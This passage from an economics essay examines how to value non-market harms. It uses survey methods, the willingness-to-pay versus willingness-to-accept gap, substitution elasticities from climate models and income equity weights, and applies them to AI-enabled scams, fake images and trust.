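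But the bias can go the other way when people expect their answers to affect policy and know that they would have to pay. Carson and his colleagues collected 616 comparisons between contingent valuation surveys and methods based on behaviour. On average, the survey value was 0.89 times the behavioural one. This is good evidence about places that people visit and risks they face at work, but economists can't check non-use values this way, because surveys are the only method they have for estimating them.

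Some people give no usable answer. Someone may vote against paying to prevent an oil spill because they think the oil company should pay, even if the spill would upset them greatly. Arrow and colleagues therefore wanted surveys to offer a "no answer" option and ask people why they voted as they did. Researchers often remove such protest answers before calculating the average, which can leave an unrepresentative group. A survey about fake images would have the same problem, since many victims would reasonably say that the company whose tool made the images should pay. Others may refuse on principle to put any price on the harm.

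### The quarrel over "no number"

Arrow and colleagues gave the method cautious approval. They wanted face-to-face interviews, a yes-or-no vote instead of an open question about the most a person would pay, and reminders that money spent on one cause can't be spent on others. They put the burden of proof on the designers of each new survey until the government had built up a set of reliable surveys for comparison. A survey that met these conditions could be "the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment".

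In *Contingent Valuation: From Dubious to Hopeless*, the MIT economist Jerry Hausman (2012) argues that three problems with surveys asking people what they would pay for something remained after two decades of research. People overstate what they would pay, they demand far more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and their answers change too little with the amount on offer. He believes that many respondents invent their answers on the spot.

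Hausman's preferred test is whether the values people state in surveys add up. One group would price the protection of Prince William Sound. A second group, told that Prince William Sound was already safe, would price the protection of an invented Prince Andrew Sound. A third would price the protection of both together. If people have settled preferences, the first two values should add up to the third. Hausman expects the third to be little more than either of the first two, and says he would reconsider if surveys routinely passed the test.

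Carson answers that people fail this test with ordinary goods too. In one experiment, students' values for coffee and pizza did not add up. This is a fair defence against the charge that surveys make people unusually irrational, but it is less helpful to someone who needs the total. Economists can work out the value of pizza sales from receipts, but they have no receipts for things that are never sold.

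Carson and Hausman also disagree about the alternative to a survey. Carson, like the climate modellers, argues that leaving a loss out values it at zero. Hausman wants to give the survey no weight in the decision, but the loss itself could still count. Congress could judge how much it matters, or trustees could work out what it would cost to restore the damaged habitat. He prefers "no number" to a number from contingent valuation. His position makes sense for a shoreline, which trustees can restore, but is harder to apply when nobody knows how to restore what was lost.

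Both men had taken sides in the original case. Carson led the economic work for the government's claim over the spill, and Hausman edited the volume of research Exxon had sponsored. In *From Hopeless to Curious?* (2013), Haab, Interis and colleagues accused Hausman of reviewing the evidence selectively, but did not say the method's defenders had won. Their coauthor John Whitehead was still publishing replies in 2024 to a later book criticizing the method.

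Arrow and colleagues also noted that market researchers had found surveys more reliable for learning which of two products people prefer than for learning how much they will pay for either. If the same holds for harms, a survey could help a government choose between spending to reduce voice-clone scams and spending to reduce fake sexual images, even if neither harm's estimated price could safely be compared with the cost of a new rule.

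### What people would pay for Facebook, and what they would take to leave

In *Valuing Facebook* (2019), Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar at Harvard, found a large gap between willingness to pay and willingness to accept, even though Facebook is much easier to value than a distant shoreline because its users know it well. In a pilot study of 439 users, he asked some the most they would pay for Facebook each month and others the least they would take to stop using it. The median answers were $1 and $59, and 46% of the first group would pay nothing.

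He then surveyed a nationally representative sample about nine platforms. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, gives these monthly figures for people who already used each one:

| Platform | Median willingness to pay | Median willingness to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | $5 | $99 |
| Instagram | $5 | $100 |
| YouTube | $5 | $88 |
| LinkedIn | $8 | $99 |
| WhatsApp | $10 | $100 |

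In many earlier experiments, people demanded about twice as much to give up a thing as they would pay for it. For Facebook the ratio is about 20, and the welfare formula used earlier to explain the consumption equivalent cannot account for it. If paying for something leaves a person with a share k of their consumption, the formula makes the ratio of willingness to accept to willingness to pay 1/k. Someone on $40,000 a year who would pay $5 a month for Facebook keeps 99.85% of their consumption, so they should accept $5.01 a month to leave. A ratio of 20 would require a person willing to pay 95% of everything they consume.

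Carson points out that economic theory allows much larger gaps for things that market goods cannot easily replace. But a service that nothing else can replace ought to be worth more than $5 a month to someone about to lose it. Sunstein suspects that the low figure is partly a protest against paying for something that has always been free. He also suggests that some users wouldn't pay to keep using Facebook because they think they are wasting their time on it. The high figure may also be a protest, and people who name it may give little thought to what else they could do with the money. Sunstein (2025) concedes in *Willingness To Pay* that nobody fully understands the gap.

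### A month without Facebook

A gap between two stated prices cannot show which one is closer to the real effect on people's lives. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) compared stated prices with how people felt after giving up Facebook. According to Sunstein, the researchers asked 2,743 users how much they would accept to deactivate their accounts for four weeks, and the median answer was $100. The researchers took the 61% who wanted less than $102, paid a randomly chosen half to deactivate, and kept the other half on Facebook as a control group.

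Those who left Facebook became happier, more satisfied with their lives, less anxious and less depressed. The improvement was small, at 25% to 40% of the usual benefit of therapy. They also knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Afterwards they used Facebook less, but most still wanted to be paid to stay away. Sunstein puts their median price for another month off it at about $86.

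People put a price of about $100 on losing Facebook for a month, but they said they felt better without it. Correcting for exaggeration, such as by dividing every answer by two, would not reconcile the two measures, because the corrected price would still indicate a loss.

The price was not necessarily just a mistake. People care about more than their mood, and some may accept a little extra anxiety in return for news and contact with their families. Sunstein also suggests that people may have remembered their first answer and adjusted it only slightly. They may have wanted to be on Facebook because their friends were. And the experiment left out the users who asked for the most money, who may have missed Facebook much more. But Allcott and colleagues seem right to conclude that the usual measures may overstate how much users gain. If an AI companion fosters dependence, the same method could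 count the user's reluctance to leave as evidence of a large benefit.

### The price of a month without AI

Economists have already applied the method to generative AI to estimate its consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay for it. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated that Americans gained $97 billion in consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024, in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025). Four leading companies earned about $7 billion in the United States from these products that year.

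Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, set out the calculation in full. In March 2026 they asked 2,000 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum of money. Each person saw one offer, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. After removing some respondents, the researchers fitted a curve to the remaining 1,908 answers:

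P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

where p is the offer, α sets how willing people are to leave at any price and β is how strongly they respond to a larger offer. Half of users accept at the median price, which is e^(−α/β), or $11.48. To get the mean, the researchers add up the share of people who would refuse at every price from zero to $500, and this gives $124.50. They then multiply by users and months:

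$124.50 × 115.33 million × 12 = $172.3 billion a year

The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users put a very high value on these tools. If every user valued them at the median, the total would be about $16 billion. The mean is the correct figure for a total, but it depends heavily on the upper limit the researchers set. The published mean and median imply a β of about 0.41. When β is below one, so many people on the curve refuse even very large offers that the mean is infinite without a limit. On the same curve, raising the limit from $500 to $1,000 would lift the mean to about $200 and the total to nearly $280 billion.

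Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their limit conservative because 12% of respondents refused even $500. They acknowledge that people may answer differently when no money changes hands, and that they did not count side effects such as "digital addiction" or the loss of expertise. Valuations can also change quickly. In a smaller survey in December 2024, the median valuation was only $0.52. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, although the average user's valuation had fallen slightly since March.

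### Who holds the right

The choice between willingness to pay and willingness to accept depends on who is entitled to what. A researcher who asks a woman what she would pay to stop strangers from cloning her voice assumes that they may do so unless she pays. If the researcher instead asks how much she would accept to allow it, the assumption is that she has the right to refuse.

Suppose that 200 million adults would each pay $5 a month to prevent cloning but would want $99 a month to permit it, as with Facebook. The yearly harm is $12 billion by the first measure and about $238 billion by the second. Even though people's preferences are the same in both cases, a rule that prevents all of the harm at a cost of $50 billion a year would fail a cost-benefit test on the first measure and easily pass on the second.

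In most cases of misuse, the offender clearly has no right to do what they did, as when someone defrauds a grandmother or makes sexual images of a classmate. The loss should therefore be measured by the compensation the victim would accept. Arrow and colleagues agree that willingness to accept is the correct measure for damage that has already happened. They recommended willingness to pay only because they expected people to exaggerate the compensation they would need. A government that uses willingness to pay for this reason should say that its figure is deliberately low, and should not treat it as the size of the harm.

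Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured AI's benefits by willingness to accept because users already have the tools. By the same reasoning, willingness to accept should also measure the loss to people who could until recently trust a familiar voice on the telephone. If an analyst counts the benefits at what people would accept and the harms at what they would pay, the comparison is biased towards AI from the start. Leaving the harms out altogether increases the bias. A finance ministry would then compare $183 billion a year in benefits with little more than the fraud losses that victims had reported.

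An economist who rejects survey values for AI's harms because people exaggerate, or because the answer depends on how the researchers ask, has the same reasons to reject the $183 billion benefit figure. Hausman's criticisms apply with more force to the less familiar harm, which is a reason to treat the two sides differently. People can imagine doing without a chatbot for a month, but few have thought about what a slightly higher risk of impersonation is worth to them. Even so, the Facebook experiment shows that familiarity does not make a stated price reliable, and the $500 limit affects the benefit figure however well people know the product.

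## Whether more consumption can make up for the loss

Compensation is the right measure for most AI misuse, but only if some sum of money would compensate the victim. Whether more consumption can make up for a loss depends on how easily other goods can replace what was lost and how much of it is gone. If a lost harvest is valued at 1% of consumption, about 1% more consumption would make up for it, but the same may not be true of a lost species or a loss of trust given the same value. An official who reads the 1% figure will probably assume that it is true in every case.

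### Where compensation runs out

Climate economists who treat a non-market good separately usually describe welfare with a constant-elasticity function:

U = [(1 − γ) × C^((σ−1)/σ) + γ × E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here C is consumption, E is the quantity of the non-market good, γ is the weight people give to that good, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. If E were for sale and its price rose by 1% relative to everything else, people would buy σ% less of it relative to everything else. When σ is infinite, the two goods are perfect substitutes, and a fixed amount of one always replaces a unit of the other. When σ is zero, they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. The logarithmic formula used earlier to explain the consumption equivalent is the case where σ equals one, apart from a small difference in the weights.

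Let σ be 0.5 and γ be 0.1. The function then simplifies to

U = 1 / (0.9/C + 0.1/E)

If C and E both start at 1, welfare is 1. Now suppose E falls by half. To bring welfare back to 1, consumption must satisfy

0.9/C + 0.1/0.5 = 1

C = 0.9/0.8 = 1.125

So the person needs 12.5% more consumption. If E falls to a fifth, the second term rises to 0.5, so C has to be 1.8 and the person needs 80% more consumption. If E falls to a tenth, the second term is already 1, so the first would have to be zero, which no finite amount of consumption can achieve.

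The table gives the extra consumption needed for three values of σ.

| What is left of the non-market good | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-tenths | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Half | 6.6% | 8.0% | 12.5% |
| A fifth | 12.7% | 19.6% | 80% |
| A tenth | 15.8% | 29.2% | No amount is enough |
| None | 23.5% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough |

The value of σ hardly matters for a loss of a tenth, so an analyst can give a reasonable figure without knowing it, but for a loss of nine-tenths it determines whether compensation is possible at all. The exact point at which compensation becomes impossible also depends on γ. If σ is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, compensation is already impossible once E has fallen to a fifth of its original level.

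The consumption equivalent hides this limit, because some cut in consumption would lower welfare as much as the loss does, even when no amount of extra consumption could make up for it. In the example with σ at 0.5, losing nine-tenths of E lowers welfare as much as losing half of all consumption. An economist could correctly report the loss as 50% of consumption, even though making the person a thousand times richer would not restore their welfare.

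### A price that rises with scarcity

The same function shows how the value of a non-market good changes over time. The price of E in terms of C is the amount of consumption that would make up for losing one small unit of E:

p = γ/(1 − γ) × (C/E)^(1/σ)

Its growth rate is therefore

growth of p = (1/σ) × (growth of C − growth of E)

If consumption grows by 2% a year and the good shrinks by 1% a year, the price rises by 6% a year (2 × 3%) when σ is 0.5, but by only 1.5% a year (0.5 × 3%) when σ is 2. After 50 years, the price is about 18 times as high in the first case and about twice as high in the second.

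A rise in the price of a damaged good can outweigh discounting. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a dollar of damage in 50 years counts as about 14 cents today. But if the good's price rises by 6% a year, losing a unit of it in 50 years counts for more than losing a unit now.

Sterner and Persson (2008) illustrate the mechanism with food in *An Even Sterner Review*. If farming makes up 24% of world output, losing 1% of the harvest might cost 0.24% of output. Losing half the harvest would cost far more than 12%, because people would bid up the price of the remaining food until they were spending nearly everything on it.

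### What happened when modellers dropped easy substitution

Sterner and Persson argued that the main climate models all assume perfect substitution, so that a dollar of material goods makes up for a dollar of any climate damage. They added a separate environmental good to DICE, with a weight of 10% and an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5. To isolate the effect of substitution, they ran the model with the same non-market damage counted once as lost consumption and once as a loss of the environmental good.

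When the damage counted as lost consumption and the discount rate was high, the policy that maximised welfare let the world warm by more than 3.5°C. When the damage counted as a loss of the environmental good, the best policy at the same discount rate kept warming to slightly more than 2°C. That is close to the result with the very low discount rate used in the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. But when Sterner and Persson raised σ to one, the effect almost disappeared. Their result therefore depends on a σ of 0.5, which they assumed because they thought σ would be hard to estimate well.

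Drupp and Hänsel showed in *Relative Prices and Climate Policy* (2021) that DICE had never really assumed perfect substitution. It multiplies output by the share that survives climate damage, so non-market losses behave roughly as if σ were one. This would explain why Sterner and Persson's run with a σ of one gave results so similar to the standard model's.

Drupp and Hänsel had two kinds of evidence for σ. Other modellers' assumptions corresponded to a value of about 0.7, while valuation studies pointed to about 1.3. Drupp and Hänsel chose about 0.9. At that value, the price of non-market goods rises by 4.1% a year in 2020, slowing to 1.9% a year in 2100, and the social cost of carbon is more than 50% higher than with perfect substitutes. The choice between 0.7 and 1.3 has an even larger effect. The social cost of carbon in 2020 is $117 a tonne at 0.7 and $70 at 1.3, and by 2100 these figures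 rise to $1,035 and $442.

In Drupp and Hänsel's model, nearly all of the price increase comes from growing consumption. They assume a world government that manages the climate as well as possible, so the non-market good hardly shrinks. They acknowledge that real ecosystems are declining much faster.

Bastien-Olvera and Moore changed more of DICE. In their version, nature is an input to ordinary production, a source of services such as recreation, and something people value simply because it exists. Warming damages the stock of nature itself, so the losses persist. The welfare-maximising carbon tax for 2020, which equals the social cost of carbon under the best policy, is $160 a tonne, compared with $28 in standard DICE.

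Much of this more than fivefold increase comes from lasting damage to something the economy uses. Difficult substitution does not explain it, because their σ of about 2.5 makes substitution fairly easy. Including nature in ordinary production raised the tax to $72, before they had added any separate environmental good to the welfare function. Adding ecosystem services brought it to $133, and existence value accounted for the rest. But in a simpler illustration that changes only σ, Bastien-Olvera and Moore find that the same ecological decline costs seven times as much at a σ of 0.5 as with perfect substitutes.

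### How economists estimate σ for nature

Since nobody sells these goods, economists estimate σ indirectly. In the constant-elasticity function, if consumption rises by 1% and E stays the same, willingness to pay for a little more of E rises by 1/σ%. So σ is one divided by the income elasticity of willingness to pay. Modellers also use this income elasticity to transfer survey values from one country to another.

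Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2025), in *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay*, collected 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 396 contingent valuation studies. They found an income elasticity of about 0.6, which makes σ about 1.7. The elasticity was lowest for ecosystems that purify water and treat waste, at 0.4 (σ = 2.5), and highest for the spiritual and religious value of nature, at 0.9 (σ = 1.1). It seems plausible that a wetland's water treatment is easier to replace than a sacred site.

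The 95% confidence interval for the average elasticity is fairly narrow, at about 0.5 to 0.7, but it understates the uncertainty. Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2023) report in a preprint of the same study that removing most of the statistical controls lowers the elasticity to 0.38, which raises σ to 2.6. Their estimates for North and South America are too imprecise to distinguish from zero. All the data come from the kind of survey that Hausman wants governments to ignore.

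Another problem is that when a survey asked about changes of several sizes, the researchers used the smallest, because it was closest to what respondents knew. This is sensible for estimating a price today. But σ makes a large difference to the compensation only when the loss is large, and the estimate may not hold for losses of that size.

Some evidence suggests that money becomes a poorer replacement for a species as the species gets closer to disappearing. Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller (2025), in *Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods*, combined survey values for particular species with data on how abundant each one is. They estimated an elasticity of substitution (σ) between 1.96 and 2.27 for the species as a whole, but only 0.881 for critically endangered species. A function with a constant σ cannot represent this difference.

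Compensation may still be possible in practice when σ is just below one. If σ stayed at 0.881 and the weight were 0.1, E would have to fall to about one 25-millionth of its original level before extra consumption could no longer make up for the loss. It is more worrying that σ could keep falling as the good becomes scarcer. Sterner and Persson add that an average σ is misleading when a bundle contains different goods. The goods that are hardest to replace rise fastest in price, so they come to dominate the total.

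Governments need a number in the meantime. *Accounting for the increasing benefits from scarce ecosystems* (Drupp, Hänsel and colleagues, 2024) recommends raising the value of ecosystem services in line with income, which amounts to a σ of one. The paper presents this as a compromise between surveys, which imply an elasticity of 0.4 to 0.8, and experts, who have used values of up to 2. If income grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is also 2%, the rule adds 131% to the present value of a century of unchanging ecosystem services. Many governments already make a similar adjustment for health and travel time, and the Netherlands raises the value of ecosystem services by 1% a year.

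### What σ could mean for trust, autonomy and manipulation

Nobody appears to have estimated σ for trust, autonomy or freedom from manipulation. Drupp and Hänsel searched for studies of non-market goods and found 40 they could use. These cover nature, health, the risk of death and cultural goods, but none of the three that matter most here. Even for the risk of death, which economists have studied for decades, the studies imply values of σ from 0.3 to 2.1, so a first estimate for trust would probably settle very little.

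Sterner and Persson come closest to discussing trust when they mention conflict and forced migration. They think it reasonable to assume that material goods are a very poor substitute for being free of such upheaval. This assumption is a judgement, and it concerns wars over water more than forged recordings.

The best argument that money can replace some lost trust is that people already buy protection. A company can pay for security software and a second employee to confirm each transfer. A reader can subscribe to a newspaper that checks its pictures, and someone whose face appears in a fake advertisement can hire a lawyer. Economists call this defensive expenditure. Suppose a household pays $120 a year for a service that screens calls for cloned voices. If the service catches every fake and causes no trouble, the household loses only the $120 a year. If the service catches four in five,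 the household recovers most of what it lost but may not be able to buy the rest at any price.

The household must also trust the company that screens its calls. A criminal can sell a fake screening service, copy a law firm's website or imitate the newspaper. Buying a replacement for trust requires some trust, and so does nearly every other purchase, because people pay for things they haven't yet received and sign contracts they expect others to honour. Solow, whom Bastien-Olvera and Moore quote, wrote in 1974 that if other inputs could fully replace natural resources, "exhaustion is just an event, not a catastrophe". It is hard to imagine an economy that could run out of trust without catastrophe.

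If consumption itself depends on trust, compensation has to cover both the loss of trust and the consumption lost as a result. In the example with σ at 0.5, a person who lost half of E needed 12.5% more consumption. Suppose the loss of trust also makes trade harder and reduces consumption by 5%. The person's consumption then has to rise from 0.95 to 1.125 times its original level, an increase of 18%. Bastien-Olvera and Moore's results for nature suggest that this effect on production could matter more than the exact value of σ. It would also be easier to measure, since part of the damage would show up in output. But much depends on how far trust falls and on trust being shared, since one household's purchases do little to restore it for others.

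Money could fail to compensate for lost autonomy for a simpler reason. If the grandmother's children have taken over her bank account, any compensation goes into an account she does not control. She may eat better and live in a warmer flat, but she cannot use the money to regain control of her life. If she had lost only a little independence, she could have used the money to get it back, perhaps by paying an adviser to check large transfers while she kept the final say. Here too, money seems to replace small losses better than large ones.

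Drupp and Hänsel's welfare function can represent this by replacing E with E − Ē, where Ē is a minimum that people will not trade for anything. Their examples include the air and water needed to survive, and sacred sites. As E approaches Ē, substitution becomes harder, whatever the value of σ. The minimum made almost no difference in their climate results, because the best policy kept E far above it. Someone whose relatives make every decision for her may be much closer to the minimum for autonomy. An economist can use such a minimum without deciding whether anyone should trade autonomy at all.

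Small amounts of manipulation again look easy to offset. People put up with pushy advertising in return for free apps, although few know how much manipulation they are accepting. Heavy manipulation is harder to offset, because compensation works only if the recipient can judge what to spend it on. An extra $1,000 helps someone less if her AI companion can talk her into spending it on upgrades.

An economist could try to estimate σ for trust in the usual way. If households on $40,000 a year would pay $100 a year to keep familiar voices reliable, and households on $80,000 would pay $150, the income elasticity is ln 1.5 / ln 2, or 0.58, and σ is about 1.7, the same as for nature. But the richer households may already have better protection, so they start with more of E and offer less for further improvement. In that case, the estimate would make trust look easier to replace than it is. The survey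 would also need a scale that defines what half as much trust means.

The uncertainty about σ would matter more if AI made people much richer. If trust shrinks by 1% a year while consumption grows by 2%, the price of trust rises by 1.8% a year if σ is 1.7 and by 6% if σ is 0.5. If AI raises consumption growth to 5%, those figures become 3.5% and 12%. An economist who counts the extra growth as a benefit of AI but keeps the price of trust fixed will therefore understate the loss, and the error increases with the growth rate.

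## Adding losses across people of different incomes

If people will pay more for trust as they get richer, rich people today will probably pay more for it than poor people will. Someone with little money can't spend much on safety, however frightened they are, so the gap need not mean that the poor care less. Adding up willingness to pay across a population therefore gives the same injury less weight when the victim is poor.

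Suppose two people face the same one-in-10,000 risk of death. One earns $60,000 a year and would pay $1,000 to remove the risk, which makes the value of a statistical life $10 million. The other earns $6,000 and would pay $100, which makes the value $1 million. A government that used these figures to decide whom to protect would choose one richer person over nine poorer ones.

### The dispute of 1995

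In 1995 this problem caused a diplomatic row. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, was preparing its second report. David Pearce, an economist at University College London, led the chapter on the social costs of warming, which relied largely on estimates by two members of his team, Samuel Fankhauser and Richard Tol. The chapter put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5% to 2% of world output. Lean (1995), in *One Western life is worth 15 in the Third World*, reported that the economists had valued lives at £940,000 in Europe and North America, £180,000 in the former Soviet Union and £62,500 in developing countries, where most of the deaths would occur.

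The journalist Fred Pearce reports in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, had already written to other ministers calling the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". In Geneva that July, delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries refused to accept a summary of the work. They wanted one value for every life, preferably the higher one. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group, feared that the low total would become an excuse to do nothing, because cutting emissions would cost more than 2% of world output. He also pointed out that the economists assumed poor countries would stay poor, while the IPCC's own emissions forecasts assumed they would grow.

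Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, instead used willingness to accept, which is not capped by a victim's income, and valued every life at $1.5 million. They also objected that Fankhauser had valued a hectare of wetland in China at a tenth of the value of a hectare in a rich country. They estimated total damages for 2050 at between 12% and 130% of world output. Equal values for lives explain only part of the increase, because Meyer and Cooper also added deaths from malaria and malnutrition and allowed for more warming.

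David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. He told Times Higher Education that it "simply says that people value risks differently" depending on their incomes. He said a common value might be legitimate, but the IPCC had not asked for one. He added that an average would hardly change the overall conclusions, and that nothing in science justified using the highest value for everyone. He also warned that valuing everyone equally would mean "allocating all our national income to life-saving". This last argument is weak because a world average would have lowered the value of a British life. Tol, Fankhauser and Pearce's own paper, *Equity and the aggregation of the damage costs of climate change*, proposes a correction that weights people's losses wherever the distribution of income seems unfair.

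The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers*, the text that governments finally approved, records no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them across countries. It says that valuing every life at a global average could leave total losses unchanged but place a much larger share of them in the developing world, while using the rich-country value for every life would multiply the total several times.

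Both statements can be true. Suppose, for example, that warming kills 100 people in a country where the value of a statistical life is $10 million and 900 people in a country where it is $1 million.

| Value used for each life | Rich country | Poor country | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country's own value | $1.0 billion | $0.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| The average over all 1,000 deaths, $1.9 million | $0.19 billion | $1.71 billion | $1.9 billion |
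| The rich country's value | $1.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $10.0 billion |

David Pearce could be right about the average and his critics right about the higher value. The average still matters to a government deciding where to spend money on protection, because the poor country's share of the damage rises from 47% to 90%.

### How an equity weight works

An equity weight corrects for income directly. The analyst multiplies each person's loss by

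weight = (reference income / own income)^η

where η fixes how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. With η at zero, every dollar counts the same. With η at one, a dollar counts ten times as much for someone with a tenth of the income.

If the reference income is $60,000 and η is one, the richer person's weight is 1 and the poorer person's is 10, so their payments of $1,000 and $100 both become $1,000. If η is two, a dollar is worth a hundred times as much to the poorer person, so her $100 becomes $10,000, and the same risk counts for ten times as much when she bears it. Her willingness to pay $100 then shows that she minds the risk a great deal.

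*The Use of Average Damages*, in the IPCC's third report, explains that many analysts find it unacceptable for an international policy to value lives differently, so as a compromise they apply an average of about $1 million per life everywhere. This amounts to setting η at one.

The total also depends on the reference income. If it is $6,000 instead of $60,000 and η is one, both people's losses become $100, and the total falls from $2,000 to $200. With η at two, it falls from $11,000 to $110. In *Equity weighting and the marginal damage costs of climate change*, Anthoff, Hepburn and Tol found that estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide also vary by two orders of magnitude with the choice of reference region. This choice doesn't affect whether a policy's costs exceed the damage it prevents, provided analysts weight both in the same way. Comparing weighted damage with unweighted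 costs can mislead, because a weighted dollar represents the value of a dollar to someone on the reference income.

Weights make a large difference. *Methodological aspects of recent climate change damage cost studies* (Kuik, Buchner and colleagues, 2008) cites a review in which the median estimate of the damage from a tonne of carbon was $10 without weights and $54 with them. Weights raise the estimate because poor countries are more vulnerable to warming, but their losses are small in dollars.

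Governments handle this differently. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate of the social cost of carbon uses no equity weights and scales the value of a statistical life with each country's income. The UK Treasury's *Green Book*, its manual for appraising policies, allows analysts to weight effects on richer and poorer households in Britain differently, with η at 1.3. Germany's environment agency weights climate damage across the world, using a rich region's income as the reference.

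### Scams and fake images in poorer countries

AI misuse raises the same problem when a company or government must decide whom to protect first. Suppose a messaging company can build only one scam detector this year. A detector for English would stop 1,000 frauds of $8,000 each against people who earn $60,000. A detector for Bengali would stop 10,000 frauds of $400 each against people who earn $6,000. The English detector would save $8 million and the Bengali one $4 million, so the English detector ranks first if losses are unweighted. With η at one and $60,000 as the reference income, the Bengali detector's savings are weighted up to $40 million, while the English detector's stay at $8 million.

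Fake sexual images involve no stolen sum to count, so an analyst would probably take a value from a survey in a rich country and adjust it for income, as climate modellers do for species. If the survey gives $2,000 per victim at an income of $60,000, the value at an income of $6,000 is $200 when the income elasticity, ε, is one, and about $502 when it is 0.6, the figure Drupp and colleagues found for nature. An equity weight with η at one multiplies both values by ten, to $2,000 and $5,020. The richer and poorer victims count equally only if ε and η are equal, and analysts usually take the two numbers from separate literatures.

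The transfer also assumes that the image does the same damage in both places. The harm is greater in a community where a fake could end a woman's marriage or expose her to violence from relatives, but the formula adjusts only for her income. Correcting this requires better evidence at the third step, on what happens to victims, rather than a different η.

### A little from everyone or everything from a few

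Equity weights depend on people's income before the loss, so they can miss losses that make people poor. Suppose a bank has a million customers, each living on $50,000 a year, and must choose between strict and loose screening of payments for voice-clone fraud. Strict screening delays honest payments and costs each customer $5 worth of time, or $5 million in total. Loose screening lets criminals take $40,000 from each of 100 customers, or $4 million in total. Since all the customers have the same income, they have the same weight, and loose screening looks better.

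Using a welfare function instead of fixed weights reverses the result. If welfare is the logarithm of consumption, strict screening lowers the welfare of a million people by 0.0001 units each, or 100 in total. Loose screening lowers each victim's welfare by 1.61 units, or 161 in total. Fixed weights are an approximation that works only for small losses, and each victim loses four-fifths of a year's consumption.

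Some philosophers and computer scientists object to adding at all, or at least to adding without restrictions. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) measure harm as the amount by which an action leaves a person worse off than an alternative would have, counting the alternative only up to a default level of welfare. They argue that it can mislead to total the harm to society in the obvious way, by multiplying each person's possible harm by its probability and adding the results. If a policy does one unit of harm to 1,000 people out of 100,000, the sum is the same whether the 1,000 are chosen at random or all come from one poor minority, but most people would judge the two cases very differently.

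Their remedy is to add a penalty, α, whenever the average harm in a group identified in advance exceeds the average for the whole population by more than a margin, β. In the bank's case, let α be $2 million and β be $1,000. If criminals pick all 100 victims from 2,000 recently widowed customers, the expected loss is $2,000 per customer in that group and $4 per customer across the whole bank. The penalty therefore applies, raising the harm of loose screening to $6 million and making strict screening the better choice.

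If the criminals choose at random, however, every customer has the same expected loss of $4. No group is penalized more than another, so the rule adds no penalty and loose screening again ranks higher, although 100 people still lose $40,000 each. The rule guards against unfairness to groups listed beforehand, but it does little for people whom a new kind of scam ruins at random. The curved welfare function seems the better tool for them.

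Beckers and colleagues also consider replacing probabilities with weights that reflect how people react to risk. The harm from loose screening doubles to $8 million if the bank's customers treat a one-in-10,000 risk as twice as likely as it is, and falls to zero if they ignore the risk. People tend to dismiss familiar dangers and exaggerate new ones they have only read about, and a cloned voice on the telephone could count as either.

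This method describes people's reactions well, but it is a doubtful guide for a government. In one of the paper's examples, driverless cars can travel at the speed limit, with a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash on each trip, or more slowly, with half that chance. Most people prefer the faster cars, and the method reproduces their preference by treating the smaller probability as zero. Over a billion trips, the faster cars would cause 500 more deaths.

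A plain sum still has a troubling implication. The philosopher Alastair Norcross, whom Beckers and colleagues discuss, observed that if a headache does any harm, enough headaches must add up to more harm than a death. By the same arithmetic, a fake video that irritates a billion viewers by one cent's worth each does $10 million of harm, the value of one statistical life. Economists can reply that people make such trades themselves whenever they accept a tiny risk of a fatal crash to drive to a shop for headache tablets. That is a good reply if drivers have thought about the risk, but Beckers and colleagues suspect that they treat it as zero.

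### Whether weights hide a political choice

Many economists would rather leave weights out, because a minister who reads $54 instead of $10 cannot tell how much of the difference comes from a view about inequality. Kuik and colleagues add that the usual weights assume a single decision maker for the whole world. No such decision maker exists, and real governments have duties to their own citizens. When Britain used such weights, its government valued climate damage in Britain less than the same damage from air pollution.

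They also report an argument from the economist Thomas Schelling that compensation should match what the victim lost. If a Mercedes wrecks a Fiat, the insurer pays for a Fiat. The argument is persuasive for property, including the $400 a scammer steals, but less so for a death, because the lower value placed on a life in a poor country reflects what people can afford, and nobody can replace a life for that sum.

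Leaving out the weights is still a political choice. Anthoff and Tol (2007) point out in *On International Equity Weights and National Decision Making on Climate Change* that adding losses across people with different incomes assumes some attitude to justice, whether or not the analyst states it. An unweighted sum sets η at zero, which assumes that a dollar matters as much to a millionaire as to a farm labourer.

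People usually defend the unweighted sum by arguing that governments can pursue the largest total and then redistribute the gains through taxes and benefits. The IPCC's 1995 summary accepts this argument only where institutions exist, or can be created, to redistribute the gains. Such institutions exist within many countries, but no tax system will take part of what English-speaking customers save and pass it to the Bengali speakers whom the messaging company left unprotected.

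An analyst can make the choice of weights visible by publishing both the unweighted and weighted figures, along with the value of η at which the decision changes. For the two detectors, that value is about 0.3, because the English detector saves twice as much money and 10^0.3 is about 2. Officials who think η should be 1 would disagree with those who think it should be 2 about how much the Bengali detector is worth, but both groups would build it first.

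## AI and online harms that already have a price

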